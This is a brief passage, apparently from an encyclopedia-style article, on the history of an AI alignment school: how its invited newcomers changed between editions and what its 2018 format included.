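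The core audience hardly changed, but the organisers sought newcomers from different fields over the years. In 2022 they invited biologists and economists, while in 2025 they particularly wanted people who were new to alignment but had a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. Less information survives about the format of the first two editions, but the 2018 school already had lectures, a panel discussion and social events.
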